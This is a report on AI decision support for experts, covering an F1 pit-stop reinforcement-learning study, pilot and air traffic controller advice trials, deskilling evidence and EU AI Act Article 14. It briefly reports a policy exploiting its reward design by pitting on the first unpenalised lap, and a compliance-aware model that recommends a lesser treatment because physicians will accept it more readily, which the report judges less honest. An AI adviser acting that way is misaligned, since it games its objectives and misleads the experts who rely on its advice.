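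The policy is a neural network trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Each circuit has its own policy, trained for one driver. The reward subtracts lap times and adds 300 for each championship point, with a smaller bonus for each place gained. Breaking the two-tyre rule subtracts 1,000 and removes the bonuses for points and places.

Smaller penalties discourage stops that are rarely sensible, such as any in the first five laps. With one training setting, the policy kept stopping in Miami on lap 6, the first lap without a penalty. The researchers solved this by making the policy explore more during training. They also favoured training runs that produced sensible-looking races, such as those with one to four stops and normally none in the last seven laps. Some of the policy's resemblance to a strategist therefore comes from these design choices.

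### The exact optimum for a lone driver

Without rivals or chance events, the best strategy depends only on the tyres and the time lost in stops. Suppose a tyre differs from the hardest one by o seconds a lap when new and loses s seconds a lap for each lap of age. If the set is already w laps old, a stint of j laps adds

o × j + s × [w × j + j(j − 1)/2]

seconds. An optimiser can find the combination of stints with the lowest total, including the stops. The paper's optimiser is a quadratic mixed-integer program, which guarantees the best answer for this simplified race.

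The researchers trained five PPO policies per circuit on the same task. Over a whole race, the best of the five was on average 0.46 seconds slower than the optimum, and the median was 2.5 seconds slower. Both losses are small in a race that lasts over an hour, but the median is the fairer figure because the researchers picked the best policy by its result.

This is good evidence that the training method works, but weaker evidence about the advice, because these policies were trained for the lone-driver task and different policies later raced against a full grid. The optimiser also used the simulator's tyre figures, so any mistake in them would affect both the policy and the optimum.

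### Racing against a full grid

The main comparison tested the policy and the optimiser in 20-car races, 500 times per circuit. The driver started between sixth and thirteenth. The optimiser recalculated its plan every lap but ignored rivals and couldn't anticipate safety cars.

In fully simulated races, the policy finished 0.33 positions ahead of the optimiser on average. In replays of the 2024 races, where rivals' stops and safety cars followed the real events, it finished 0.49 positions ahead. Méndez and Thraves point out that half a position per race adds up to 12 positions over a season, although places outside the top ten earn no points.

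The paper's margins of error are 0.07 and 0.06 positions, but they leave out differences between circuits and between training runs. Treating the eight circuits as the sample widens the 95% intervals to roughly 0.1 to 0.6 positions for the simulated races and 0 to 1.0 for the replays. In the Singapore replay, the policy finished 0.45 positions behind the optimiser.

The researchers also ran each driver's real starting tyres and stops through the replays. The policy beat these real strategies by 0.66 positions on average, although in Belgium the driver's real strategy beat every method.

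The replays also partly test the simulator. In all eight races, the driver's real finishing position fell within the middle 90% of the simulated ones. But on average the replays placed drivers 0.94 positions higher than they finished, an error larger than the 0.66 positions the policy is supposed to have gained.

The error may not cancel out, because it may help the policy more than the teams. Only the policy was trained to score well in the simulator. One warning sign is that the optimiser, which ignores the other 19 cars, also beat the teams' strategies by about 0.2 positions. Professional strategists may really do worse than the optimiser, but it seems likelier that the simulator gives better results to plans based on its own assumptions about tyres.

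The researchers partly guarded against this by re-estimating the tyre figures for the test races with the 2024 data included, so the policy faced slightly different tyres from those it had trained on. But the simulator's structure stayed the same, and the rivals in a replay never respond to the policy's car.

### What the 94% agreement contains

Méndez and Thraves compared decisions by replaying every driver's real race up to each lap and checking what the policy would do next. They first gave the policy extra training with random starting tyres, because it usually chose the same ones and could give poor advice when a driver had started on others. The policy matched the team's decision on 94% of laps, though they acknowledge that on most of these neither chose to stop.

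The paper doesn't report how well a policy that never pitted would have done. This report calculates that from the paper's appendices and public race records. The records are the *Race Pit Stop Summary* sheets for Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Miami from the FIA (2024), the sport's governing body; the list for Hungary from Formula 1 (2024); and Alpine's team report, *2024 Formula 1 Belgian Grand Prix, Sunday* (2024).

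| Driver and race | Laps | Laps with a stop | Laps on which the policy differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alonso, Bahrain | 57 | 15, 41 | 15, 35–40 |
| Norris, Saudi Arabia | 50 | 37 | 7, 29, 31–36 |
| Ocon, Miami | 57 | 22 | 22 |
| Tsunoda, Hungary | 70 | 29 | 29 |
| Gasly, Belgium | 44 | 9, 28 | 9, 25–28 |
| Stroll, Netherlands | 72 | At least one | 30 |
| Hülkenberg, Singapore | 62 | 29 | 29 |
| Magnussen, United States | 56 | 17, perhaps others | 3, 17, 36–37 |
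| Total | 468 | At least 10 | 28 |

Magnussen's stop on lap 17 follows from the age of his tyres later in the race. With 10 stops in all, a policy that never stopped would have agreed with the teams on

(468 − 10) / 468 = 97.9%

of laps. A few more stops by Stroll and Magnussen would lower this to about 97%, still above the trained policy's 94%. The policy that never stops would also get every driver disqualified for using only one kind of tyre. Kappa would correct for how rarely drivers stop, but the paper doesn't report it.

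Agreement on the stops themselves was poor. The policy matched the team's choice on only two of the nine stops in the table, Alonso's on lap 41 and Norris's on lap 37. In both cases it had already been recommending a stop for the previous six laps, so the match came when the driver stopped. When Gasly stopped on lap 28, the policy also recommended a stop, but for different tyres.

The policy's advice could still be good despite these disagreements, because stopping a few laps earlier or later often makes little difference. Counting by lap can also turn one disagreement about timing into six. If consecutive laps with the same recommendation count as one, the 28 laps form only 15 separate disagreements. A better measure would compare the number of stops, the tyres chosen and how many laps apart the stops were.

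The 94% also leaves out the choice of starting tyres, because the agreement review used each driver's real ones. According to *Saudi Arabian GP 2024* (2024), all but two drivers started that race on medium tyres. The policy started on softs when it could choose.

### The look-ahead display

The study's most useful idea is a display that shows the strategist the spread of finishing positions that might follow from each of the four actions. To produce it, the software forces one action on the current lap, lets the policy make the remaining decisions, and simulates the race to the end 500 times. It then repeats this for the other three actions.

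The paper's main example is lap 7 in Saudi Arabia, when a safety car came out. In this version of the race, the policy had started from Norris's grid position on soft tyres and was running sixth.

| Option on lap 7 | Average points | Difference from medium tyres |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for medium tyres (recommended) | 12.13 | |
| Stop for hard tyres | 11.59 | −0.54 ± 0.33 |
| Stop for soft tyres | 10.08 | −2.05 ± 0.40 |
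| Stay out | 9.90 | −2.23 ± 0.46 |

A car on medium or hard tyres could reach the finish without stopping again. A second set of softs would still require another stop to satisfy the two-tyre rule, and staying out would miss the chance to stop under the safety car, when a stop loses less time. A strategist who prefers hard tyres for a reason missing from the simulator, such as a weather forecast, can see that choosing them would give up about half a point, which a recommendation of medium tyres alone would not show.

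Speed is a practical problem. Running 500 simulations per option took about 50 seconds on one processor core and 13 seconds with eight processes in parallel. A normal lap there takes about 95 seconds, but a safety car can appear when the driver is only moments from the pit entrance. Using 100 simulations cuts the time to about 6 seconds with four processes, but it would more than double the margins of error, so the half-point difference between medium and hard tyres would no longer be clear.

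### Judging the 28 disagreements

Méndez and Thraves used the same method to judge the 28 laps on which the policy and the team differed. One choice scored clearly better, by more than two standard errors, on 12 of them. The policy's choice scored better on seven of these, by an average of 0.73 points, and the team's on five, by an average of 0.23.

A seven-to-five split is almost no evidence that the policy is better, since a fair coin gives at least seven heads in 12 tosses 39% of the time. The sizes of the differences look better for the policy, but one decision accounts for more than half of the total gain on the seven laps where it came out ahead. Without that decision, the average gain on those laps falls from 0.73 points to about 0.4.

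That decision comes from lap 7 of Norris's actual race. He started on medium tyres, stayed out under the safety car and stopped for softs on lap 37. The policy would have switched him to softs on lap 7 and kept them on for the remaining 44 laps, for an estimated gain of 2.9 points.

The real race suggests that stopping was a good idea. The FIA sheet lists 14 drivers who stopped on that lap, including all seven who finished ahead of Norris in the official result (Formula 1, 2024). Some of the seven had faster cars, but Norris's team-mate Piastri, who started one place ahead of him, finished fourth while Norris finished eighth.

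The choice of soft tyres is more doubtful. Formula 1's *Verstappen seals assured victory in Saudi Arabian Grand Prix* (2024) reports that several cars, including Piastri's, took hard tyres. With the tyre figures used in training, the stint formula puts the added time over 44 laps at 7.0 seconds for Norris's best set of softs and 10.5 seconds for new hards. That 3.5-second advantage would disappear if softs wore out only 17% faster than the simulator assumes. Drivers had used softs for just five stints at this circuit in the previous three seasons, so an error of that size is quite possible. The formula also assumes tyres lose speed at a steady rate, which is risky for softs run for 44 laps.

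Norris's team may also have had a reason that the simulator doesn't account for. According to Formula 1, he stayed out "seemingly to avoid a double-stack", in which one car waits in the pits while the crew changes its team-mate's tyres. The paper describes no such queue in its simulator. The safety car reduced the time lost in a stop by about 8 seconds, but waiting behind Piastri would have used up some of that saving. A strategist would know this and could use the display to decide how long a wait to accept.

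More generally, the policy and the simulator are used to evaluate their own disagreements with the team. Even the display's evaluation of the team's choice assumes that the policy makes every later decision. Méndez and Thraves acknowledge that any weakness in the policy can distort the rankings.

The display can still expose some of the policy's mistakes. In Bahrain, the policy recommended that Alonso stop for hard tyres from lap 35, but staying out did better in the simulations on laps 35 and 36. The recommended stop did better on laps 39 and 40, though on lap 40 a stop for medium tyres did better still. The simulations can therefore correct the policy's timing, but they can't reveal that the simulator models tyre wear incorrectly.

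No practising strategist tried the display, and Méndez and Thraves leave that test to future work. The display may help strategists, or they may give too much weight to differences of a fraction of a point.

### The system built on Mercedes's simulator

These problems remain even with a Formula 1 team's data, which is better than the public's. Thomas, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy*, trained a policy in the simulator of the Mercedes team, where several of them worked. In 1,920 simulations of the 2023 Bahrain race, the policy's average finishing position was 5.33, compared with 5.86 for Mercedes's own model and 5.63 for strategies picked at random from a list on the Formula 1 website. The policy's advantage over Mercedes's model is less impressive because the random picks also beat that model, although Mercedes's model did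 better than the list on average across 14 circuits.

The policies did not transfer well to other circuits. One trained only on Japan finished 1.77 positions ahead of Mercedes's model there but 4.01 behind it elsewhere. In Abu Dhabi, its usual strategy included three stops within five laps. Méndez and Thraves avoid this problem by training a new policy for each circuit, which takes about an hour and a half.

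Thomas and colleagues also trained a decision tree to imitate the policy, so that strategists could follow its reasoning. The tree matched the policy in 92.6% of cases, but a tree that always predicted "no stop" would have matched it in 93.3%. The trained tree correctly predicted both the stop and the tyres for only 45 of the policy's 342 stops, which makes it a poor guide to the decisions a strategist would most want explained.

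Thomas and colleagues didn't test their system with strategists either. An obvious next step would be to run the public study's frozen policies in Mercedes's simulator, since different people built that simulator with different data.

### Verdicts on the pit-stop study

| Possible claim | Verdict | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| PPO can find nearly optimal strategies for a lone driver | Well supported, within the simulator's assumptions | Little more is needed |
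| The policy beats the optimiser in full races | Probably true in this simulator, by an uncertain amount | More circuits and training runs |
| The policy would have beaten the teams' real strategies by 0.66 positions | Not established; the simulator's average error is larger | A second simulator, built independently |
| The policy decides as strategists do | Not supported; never stopping gives higher agreement | Agreement on stops and tyres over many more races |
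| The policy is right when it disagrees with the team | Undecided, and heavily dependent on one lap | Strategists judging both options blind |
| The display improves strategists' decisions | Plausible but untested | A trial with and without the display |

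## Designing advice that leaves the decision with the expert

Developers can use the same pit-stop policy to recommend that a strategist stop for medium tyres, or to show the likely finishing positions for all four options and let the strategist choose. They also have to decide when to show advice, whether to adapt it to each expert, and how the expert can refuse or change it. These choices can alter experts' decisions even if the underlying policy stays the same.

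### What to show

When an aircraft can't land at its destination, the pilot has to divert to another airport. An AI co-pilot could help in at least five ways.

| What the co-pilot shows | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Land at Hanover | Hides how close the alternatives were |
| A ranked list | Three airports, best first | The pilot may not look beyond the list |
| A narrowed set of actions | A choice of a few airports, with the others unavailable | The right airport may be missing |
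| Predicted outcomes for each option | Arrival time and remaining fuel for every airport | Takes longer to read, and errors in the predictions are hard to spot |
| Information without a recommendation | Weather and runway data, with possible problems highlighted | The pilot does more of the work, and the highlights can still mislead |

#### A narrowed set of actions

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested the narrowed set on 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds in total of an online firefighting game on a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, and the remaining fires spread at random to neighbouring tiles. Players aimed to finish with as many healthy tiles as possible.

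An AI agent gave every burning tile a value, which the software rescaled so that the best tile scored 1 and the worst 0. The player could choose the best tile or any other tile a for which

value(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

The setting ε controls how much choice the player has, and W is a small random boost, usually below 0.02. Suppose four tiles have values of 1, 0.93, 0.60 and 0. If ε is 0.1, the player can choose between the first two. If ε is 1, all four are available, and if ε is 0, only the tile the agent rates highest is available.

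The random boost makes the players' average score change smoothly as ε changes, so similar values of ε should give similar scores. Straitouri and colleagues used this to design an efficient search for the best value. The search tries a few values, drops the ranges that do clearly worse, and divides the rest more finely. Since it covers both full freedom and almost none, the best value should do at least as well on average as the person or the agent alone.

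At the best setting, close to 0.1, players did 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the agent. The score counts tiles that catch fire, so for every 100 tiles that unaided players lost, the agent lost about 72 and the supported players about 70. Most of the improvement came from steering people towards the agent's choices, and their own judgement added a little more. Person and system together did better than either alone, which is called complementarity. The 2.31% is probably slightly too high, because Straitouri and colleagues picked the best of more than 40 settings and measured the gain on the same games.

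The drawback is that players could not choose an excluded tile, even with a good reason. This probably mattered little in the game, where the agent's valuations used the state of the same map. But a physician may have information about the patient that the software lacks, and may need a treatment that it has excluded. An average gain doesn't rule out serious harm in such cases. A real co-pilot could let the expert see and choose the excluded options with an extra click, but this would also allow some of the mistakes that excluding them prevents, and the study didn't test it.

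#### Recommendations and continuous support

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) compared recommendations with help that starts before a decision is needed. They put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator with a tablet that listed nearby airports and details such as their weather, runways and the fuel left on arrival. The pilots worked in four groups of eight.

One group saw up to three recommended airports when an emergency occurred. Another had continuous support, with a tablet that highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight but never recommended one. A third group had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The last group had only the plain table, and only in emergencies.

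In the most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport suddenly closed. The tablet recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but its scoring did not account for other aircraft diverting there. In the real event that the scenario was based on, Hanover had filled up. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

| Version | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
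| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. If recommendations alone and the combined version were equally risky, chance would produce a gap as large as six against three about 16% of the time. The study is therefore fair evidence that recommendations can make experts overlook something, but weak evidence that continuous support prevents this.

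Information without a recommendation also influenced pilots. The tablet marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots considered the runway safe, but many who saw the red marking found it hard to ignore. Seven of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Berlin, compared with four of the eight with continuous support.

Recommendations didn't save time compared with continuous support. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with the combined version were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although this difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). Many pilots with the combined version had already settled on Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while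 pilots who had only the recommendation had to check it first.

The heart attack scenario also shows why it is risky to use a panel's opinion as the reference decision. A panel of four other pilots had told the researchers beforehand that they would fly to Faro or return to Tenerife. Yet 31 of the 32 pilots in the study chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI help. An AI co-pilot that recommended Casablanca would have disagreed with the panel even though its advice matched the choice of almost everyone who faced the decision.

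Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the plain table provided. Developers should probably try a plain table first, since it needs no policy and can't bias anyone towards a bad recommendation. The order of the table still matters, because without recommendations it listed the closest airports first, and pilots in a hurry often considered only the top one.

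### Before or after the expert decides

If experts see the advice only after committing to a choice, it can't influence their first judgement. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, but participants disliked it and got no help while working out their own answer. One pilot in the diversion study compared this approach to good cockpit practice, in which a captain asks for the first officer's view before giving an opinion. If the captain speaks first, the first officer may just agree, and the crew loses its second check.

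Wolczynski and colleagues design their advisers to give advice after the expert has made an initial decision, an order some hospitals already use. Their example is ClearRead Xray, which offers its advice after a physician has read the X-ray. This order also gives researchers a reference decision that the advice has not influenced.

Air traffic controllers may need the opposite order. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, recommend giving advice before the controller has decided how to act. Their guidelines come from MAHALO, a European project on AI advice for controllers. A controller with several conflicts to resolve has little time to solve each one and then reconsider it.

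The right order therefore depends largely on how much time the expert has. A tumour board that meets weekly can easily record its decision before looking at the advice. A pilot or controller with only a minute or two may do better with information that builds up before the decision, as it did with continuous support.

### Withholding advice

Many co-pilots give the same kind of advice on every case. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, in *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat giving no advice as an action the policy can choose. If A is the set of actions available to the person, the co-pilot chooses from

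A ∪ {∅}

where ∅ means withholding advice. In this model, the person has a default action, d, and accepts a recommendation a with probability ψ(a). If Q(a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a, then

value of recommending a = ψ(a) × Q(a) + [1 − ψ(a)] × Q(d)

value of withholding advice = Q(d)

For a single decision, advice is worth giving only if the recommended action is better than what the person would have done anyway. Over many decisions, past advice also affects how likely the person is to accept new advice, so a poor recommendation now may make them less receptive to a good one later.

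In this model, the best advice can differ from the best action. Suppose a physician's default treatment is worth 50 points. Treatment X is worth 100, but the physician would accept it only 20% of the time. Treatment Y is worth 80, and the physician would accept it 70% of the time. Recommending X gives an expected 60 points and recommending Y gives 71, so the policy would recommend Y even though X is worth more.

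That may be acceptable in a ride-sharing app, one of the paper's examples, but it seems wrong when advising a physician, who is responsible for the treatment. The physician would reasonably assume that the co-pilot recommends the treatment it rates best. Showing both treatments with their estimated values would be more honest, even if fewer physicians then chose an improvement.

Wolczynski and colleagues also weigh the benefit of advice against the time that disagreements take to resolve. Suppose there are two options, the co-pilot is right in a share p of the cases where it contradicts the expert, and the expert accepts a share s of its advice, right or wrong. Each contradiction then produces an average of

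s × (2p − 1)

extra right decisions. If p is 70% and s is 50%, this comes to 0.2, or one extra right decision for every five contradictions. At two minutes each, that decision costs ten minutes of the expert's time. This is clearly worthwhile for choosing a cancer treatment, but perhaps not for a minor prescription in a crowded clinic.

One method withholds advice when the expected benefit is too small to justify giving it. It did well in tests that combined real datasets with simulated expert reactions. To use it, a hospital would need data on how often each physician is right and what advice that physician tends to accept, and few hospitals are likely to have that data.

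A simpler rule is to interrupt only for critical decisions. The Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) describes research on co-pilots that stay in the background until the user reaches a critical state. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri are more precise, looking for situations where the possible actions differ widely in value and the person's default action is poor. The second condition avoids interrupting an expert who already handles a critical decision well.

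Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested selective help on real people, who chose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person. The software could give no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or a button that revealed the advice. They first gave 142 participants these options at random, then used the results to train policies that choose among them based on the AI's uncertainty, the participant's knowledge and how much the participant enjoys thinking hard.

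They then tested the policies in experiments with 316 and 964 participants, deliberately making the AI's recommendation wrong in 28.6% of questions. People whose help came from the policy trained for accuracy made more accurate decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation. The participants were members of the public, so specialists might respond differently. A weakness of the button was that people who don't enjoy thinking hard were unlikely to press it, while others were more than twice as likely to.

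Withholding advice can also falsely reassure experts, who may assume that the co-pilot agrees when it was too uncertain to advise or had stopped working. Penda's AI Consult partly avoids this by showing green when it finds no problem. A separate signal for cases that the software couldn't assess would help further.

### Matching the expert's own style

Air traffic controllers may reject good advice because they would have solved the problem another way. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) uses the title term for how closely a system's apparent way of solving problems matches the individual operator's. A system with high strategic conformance would turn the same aircraft in the same direction as the controller would.

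Westin, Brian Hilburn, Clark Borst and others tested the idea in the MUFASA project without building an AI. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved simulated conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they worked through the same conflicts again with what they believed was automated advice. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the waypoints so that the controllers wouldn't recognise the conflicts. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own solutions, and half replayed a colleague's different but workable ones.

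| | Advice accepted |
|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% |
| Colleague's different solution | 56.6% |
| Complex traffic | 74.6% |
| Simple traffic | 57.0% |

The controllers also responded faster to their own solutions, but they rejected about a quarter of them (61 of 256, by the count in TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*). Even a co-pilot that imitates an expert perfectly is therefore unlikely to have all its advice accepted. The controllers also accepted more than half of the solutions that differed from their own, so a high acceptance rate doesn't mean that a co-pilot recommends what the expert would choose.

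The complexity of the traffic affected controllers' acceptance of a solution about as much as whose solution it was. Controllers may have accepted more advice in complex traffic because they needed more help, or because they had less time to find fault with it. Anyone who uses acceptance to measure the quality of advice should know which explanation is right.

One reason controllers reject their own solutions is that they don't always solve the same conflict the same way. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave 14 Swedish controllers the same disguised conflict four times. Ten were consistent by at least one definition, such as always acting on the same aircraft, but only three always chose the same aircraft and turned it to the right. Controllers' general plans seem stable and the details less so, so a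 co-pilot that copies the details may be copying random variation.

Later tests found weaker effects of conformance. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) reports that 14 controllers responded similarly to matching and non-matching advice. The nine trainees among them accepted matching advice more often, but the difference was not significant.

MAHALO then tested advice from actual machine learning models on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues compared advice based on the individual controller's habits, advice based on the group's habits, and advice optimised for safe separation and short routes. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario, but least with it in one Swedish scenario.

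The personal advice may have been too crude to be a good test. Each controller had solved each conflict only six times, too few to train a stable model, so the researchers built the personal models from whatever patterns they could find. Controllers also tended to respond better to the optimised advice when its target distance between aircraft was close to the one they usually aimed for.

Explaining the advice in more detail didn't make controllers accept it more, and sometimes they accepted it less. Including the target distance in the explanation made it easier for controllers to see that the advice differed from their own preference. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people judge whether advice suits the situation, even if they then reject it. They are surely right, since an explanation that made people accept all advice would be dangerous.

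#### What greater acceptance costs

The lower acceptance of unfamiliar advice is a smaller problem than it looks, because a co-pilot that only repeated controllers' habits would offer no improvements. If controllers accepted better solutions as often as they accepted a colleague's solutions, they would still adopt 57% of the improvements.

Matching the expert's style makes more sense when several actions are about equally good. The co-pilot could first find every action that satisfies

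Q(a) ≥ max_b Q(b) − δ

and then recommend the one closest to the expert's usual solution. The margin δ is the loss that the institution will tolerate for the sake of familiarity. If turning either aircraft is equally safe, the controller gets the familiar turn. If one turn is much safer, the controller gets that one, along with an explanation of why it is better.

Cocchioni and colleagues similarly recommend that systems look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where feasible, and explain any departure from those preferences. They also warn that a system trained to mimic individuals could make air traffic control as a whole less efficient. Westin raises the ethical concern that matching someone's style can increase trust whether or not the system is reliable.

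### Making it possible to refuse

Being able to reject advice gives experts little control if they don't have enough time to think. The MUFASA controllers had 15 seconds to respond to each piece of advice. Developers can measure how long experts take to judge a case without help and check that the advice arrives at least that long before the deadline. If the advice can't arrive that early, the expert is mostly approving the co-pilot's decisions.

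Experts also need to know what the co-pilot has left out. In the diversion study, 17 of the 32 pilots raised questions about what the tablet's evaluations took into account. Zhang and colleagues had told all of them that the AI ignored anything missing from the table, yet most of those who received recommendations still forgot about traffic at Hanover. A general warning before the flight was evidently not enough. A note beside the recommendation itself, such as "other diverted aircraft not included", might work better.

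Experts should be able to change advice as easily as they accept it. MAHALO's controllers could accept a suggested turn, adjust it by a few degrees, reverse its direction or change the aircraft's altitude instead. In Sweden they could also reject the advice and work with the other aircraft. Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers liked this freedom, and argue that it is worth a slight loss of performance because people with responsibility also need authority.

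However, experts who can change the system's criteria can mistake their own preference for a second opinion. When the tablet didn't recommend the airport they preferred, some pilots relaxed its criteria until it did, then took the new recommendation as confirmation of their choice. Keeping the original recommendation on the screen would remind them that the new one partly reflects their own preference.

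Developers must also choose what happens if the expert doesn't respond. In some MUFASA runs, unanswered advice expired after 15 seconds, and in others the software carried it out. The researchers pooled the two kinds of run, so the results don't show which approach was better. Letting advice expire is the natural choice if the decision should stay with the expert. But when two aircraft are converging, doing nothing is also dangerous, so the system should raise an alarm or alert a colleague.

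Requiring experts to respond to advice doesn't ensure that they consider it. Clinicians have to acknowledge AI Consult's red alerts, but an acknowledgement can't show whether a clinician who then ignored the advice had a good reason or just clicked past the alert.

A useful record of overrides includes the expert's first choice if there was one, the advice exactly as it appeared, the final decision, the time taken and a short reason. It should also cover accepted advice, because calculating over-reliance and under-reliance requires both kinds of case. The form can bias decisions. If rejecting advice requires a written explanation and accepting it takes one click, tired experts will probably accept more. Asking for a reason in a random sample of all cases, whether the advice was accepted or rejected, would avoid this.

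### Keeping the skill to disagree

Experts can catch a co-pilot's mistakes only while they can still do the job without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect of assistance on skill by time t as

λ_t = quality of unassisted decisions after receiving assistance − quality of unassisted decisions if the person had never received it

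A negative λ_t means the person has lost skill, often called deskilling, while a positive one means that using the system has taught them something. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a history of assistance, so measuring λ_t requires a comparison group. A simple before-and-after study mixes the effect of the assistance with everything else that changed, including the patients and the experts' experience.

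The best-known evidence from real work has this weakness. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who used colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted colonoscopies in the three months afterwards. If AI caused the whole drop, about one patient in 17 had adenomas that the doctors would have found before but now missed.

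*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial found that the same class of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it less clear why doctors would have come to depend on it. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they could have become less attentive. The result justifies monitoring unassisted performance, but it isn't yet a reliable estimate of the loss.

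Experiments can control conditions better, though they usually test novices over short periods. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant and then without it. They used the assistant more when requests cost less, and those who had asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone. Weaker players may have asked more often, which could explain some of the gap. The paper concludes that the amount of independent thinking people do matters more than whether they use AI.

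Designing help that builds skill has proved difficult. Buçinca and colleagues trained some policies to improve learning, which they measured with later questions that people answered without AI help. People learned more from these policies than from the accuracy policies in only one of the two experiments, and only if they were people who don't enjoy thinking hard. The researchers suspect that the software had too few good teaching methods to choose from. The only method they knew to have experimental support was giving an explanation and leaving the person to work out the answer.

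*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) presents feedback meant to help users regulate their use of a language model by encouraging them to notice when they are handing over too much of the thinking. It also reports that assistants that guide people without giving answers can prevent a loss of performance. But researchers had not yet shown that people who use these assistants end up better than people who practise without AI.

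McLaughlin and Sinchaisri describe a related trade-off between precise instructions and general strategic advice. People may readily follow precise instructions but learn little they can use when the system is unavailable. General advice may have less effect at first but be more useful later. An air traffic co-pilot could, for example, give the heading for this case and also explain why turning an aircraft behind another usually leaves more room for error.

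For working experts, the safest approach is probably to have them decide first in a random share of cases and see the advice afterwards. They get regular practice, the patient still benefits from a second opinion, and the institution can track the quality of the first decisions over time. These cases take some extra time. To separate lost skill from other changes, the institution would still need a comparison group, such as departments that adopt the co-pilot later.

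### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

The system must enable the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

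- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The point about automation bias mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions that people make, which describes a co-pilot well. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that bought a system with a good override button but gave its doctors no time to use it would struggle to argue that its oversight was effective.

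Article 14 doesn't set a minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. Harvard's engineering school notes in its account of Buçinca's research that many such rules rest on the implicit assumption that a person will reduce an algorithm's errors. The diversion study is a good reason to test that assumption for each system. All six pilots who over-relied on the recommendation of Hanover were free to reject it and had no need to hurry.

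These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety certification under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. Aviation has its own safety rules, so Article 14 mostly affects air traffic tools indirectly, through the requirements that aviation regulators write. Pit-stop advice isn't high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 doesn't cover it.

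## Testing the expert and the co-pilot together

Researchers have to watch experts use a co-pilot to find out whether they catch its mistakes and accept its good advice. Agreement is a poor measure of this, because seeing the advice changes how often experts agree with it. An expert who accepts every recommendation will agree with the co-pilot 100% of the time, however bad the advice is.

### Recording the decision before and after the advice

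The basic design separates what the expert thought from what the advice changed:

1. The expert studies the case and records a first choice.
2. The co-pilot's advice appears as it would in real use.
3. The expert records a final choice.
4. Later events, or a panel that doesn't know who chose what, determine which choices were right.

The first choices show how well the expert does alone, the recommendations show how well the system does alone, and the final choices show how well they do together.

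People sometimes change their minds when asked the same question twice, so in a random share of cases researchers should ask for a second choice without showing advice. Deciding before seeing the advice can reduce over-reliance on it. If the advice will normally appear before the decision, the study also needs a randomly chosen group that sees it from the start.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

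Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. To turn them into rates, researchers divide by the number of cases in which the expert could have made that mistake:

over-reliance = switches to wrong advice / cases in which only the expert was right at first

under-reliance = right advice rejected / cases in which only the system was right

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity, in which the pair does better than either alone, by comparing average errors, L:

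L_together < min(L_expert, L_system)

Suppose an expert and a co-pilot each judge 100 cases with two options, and the expert then sees the advice.

| At first | Cases | Expert's final choice matches the advice | Expert's final choice is right |
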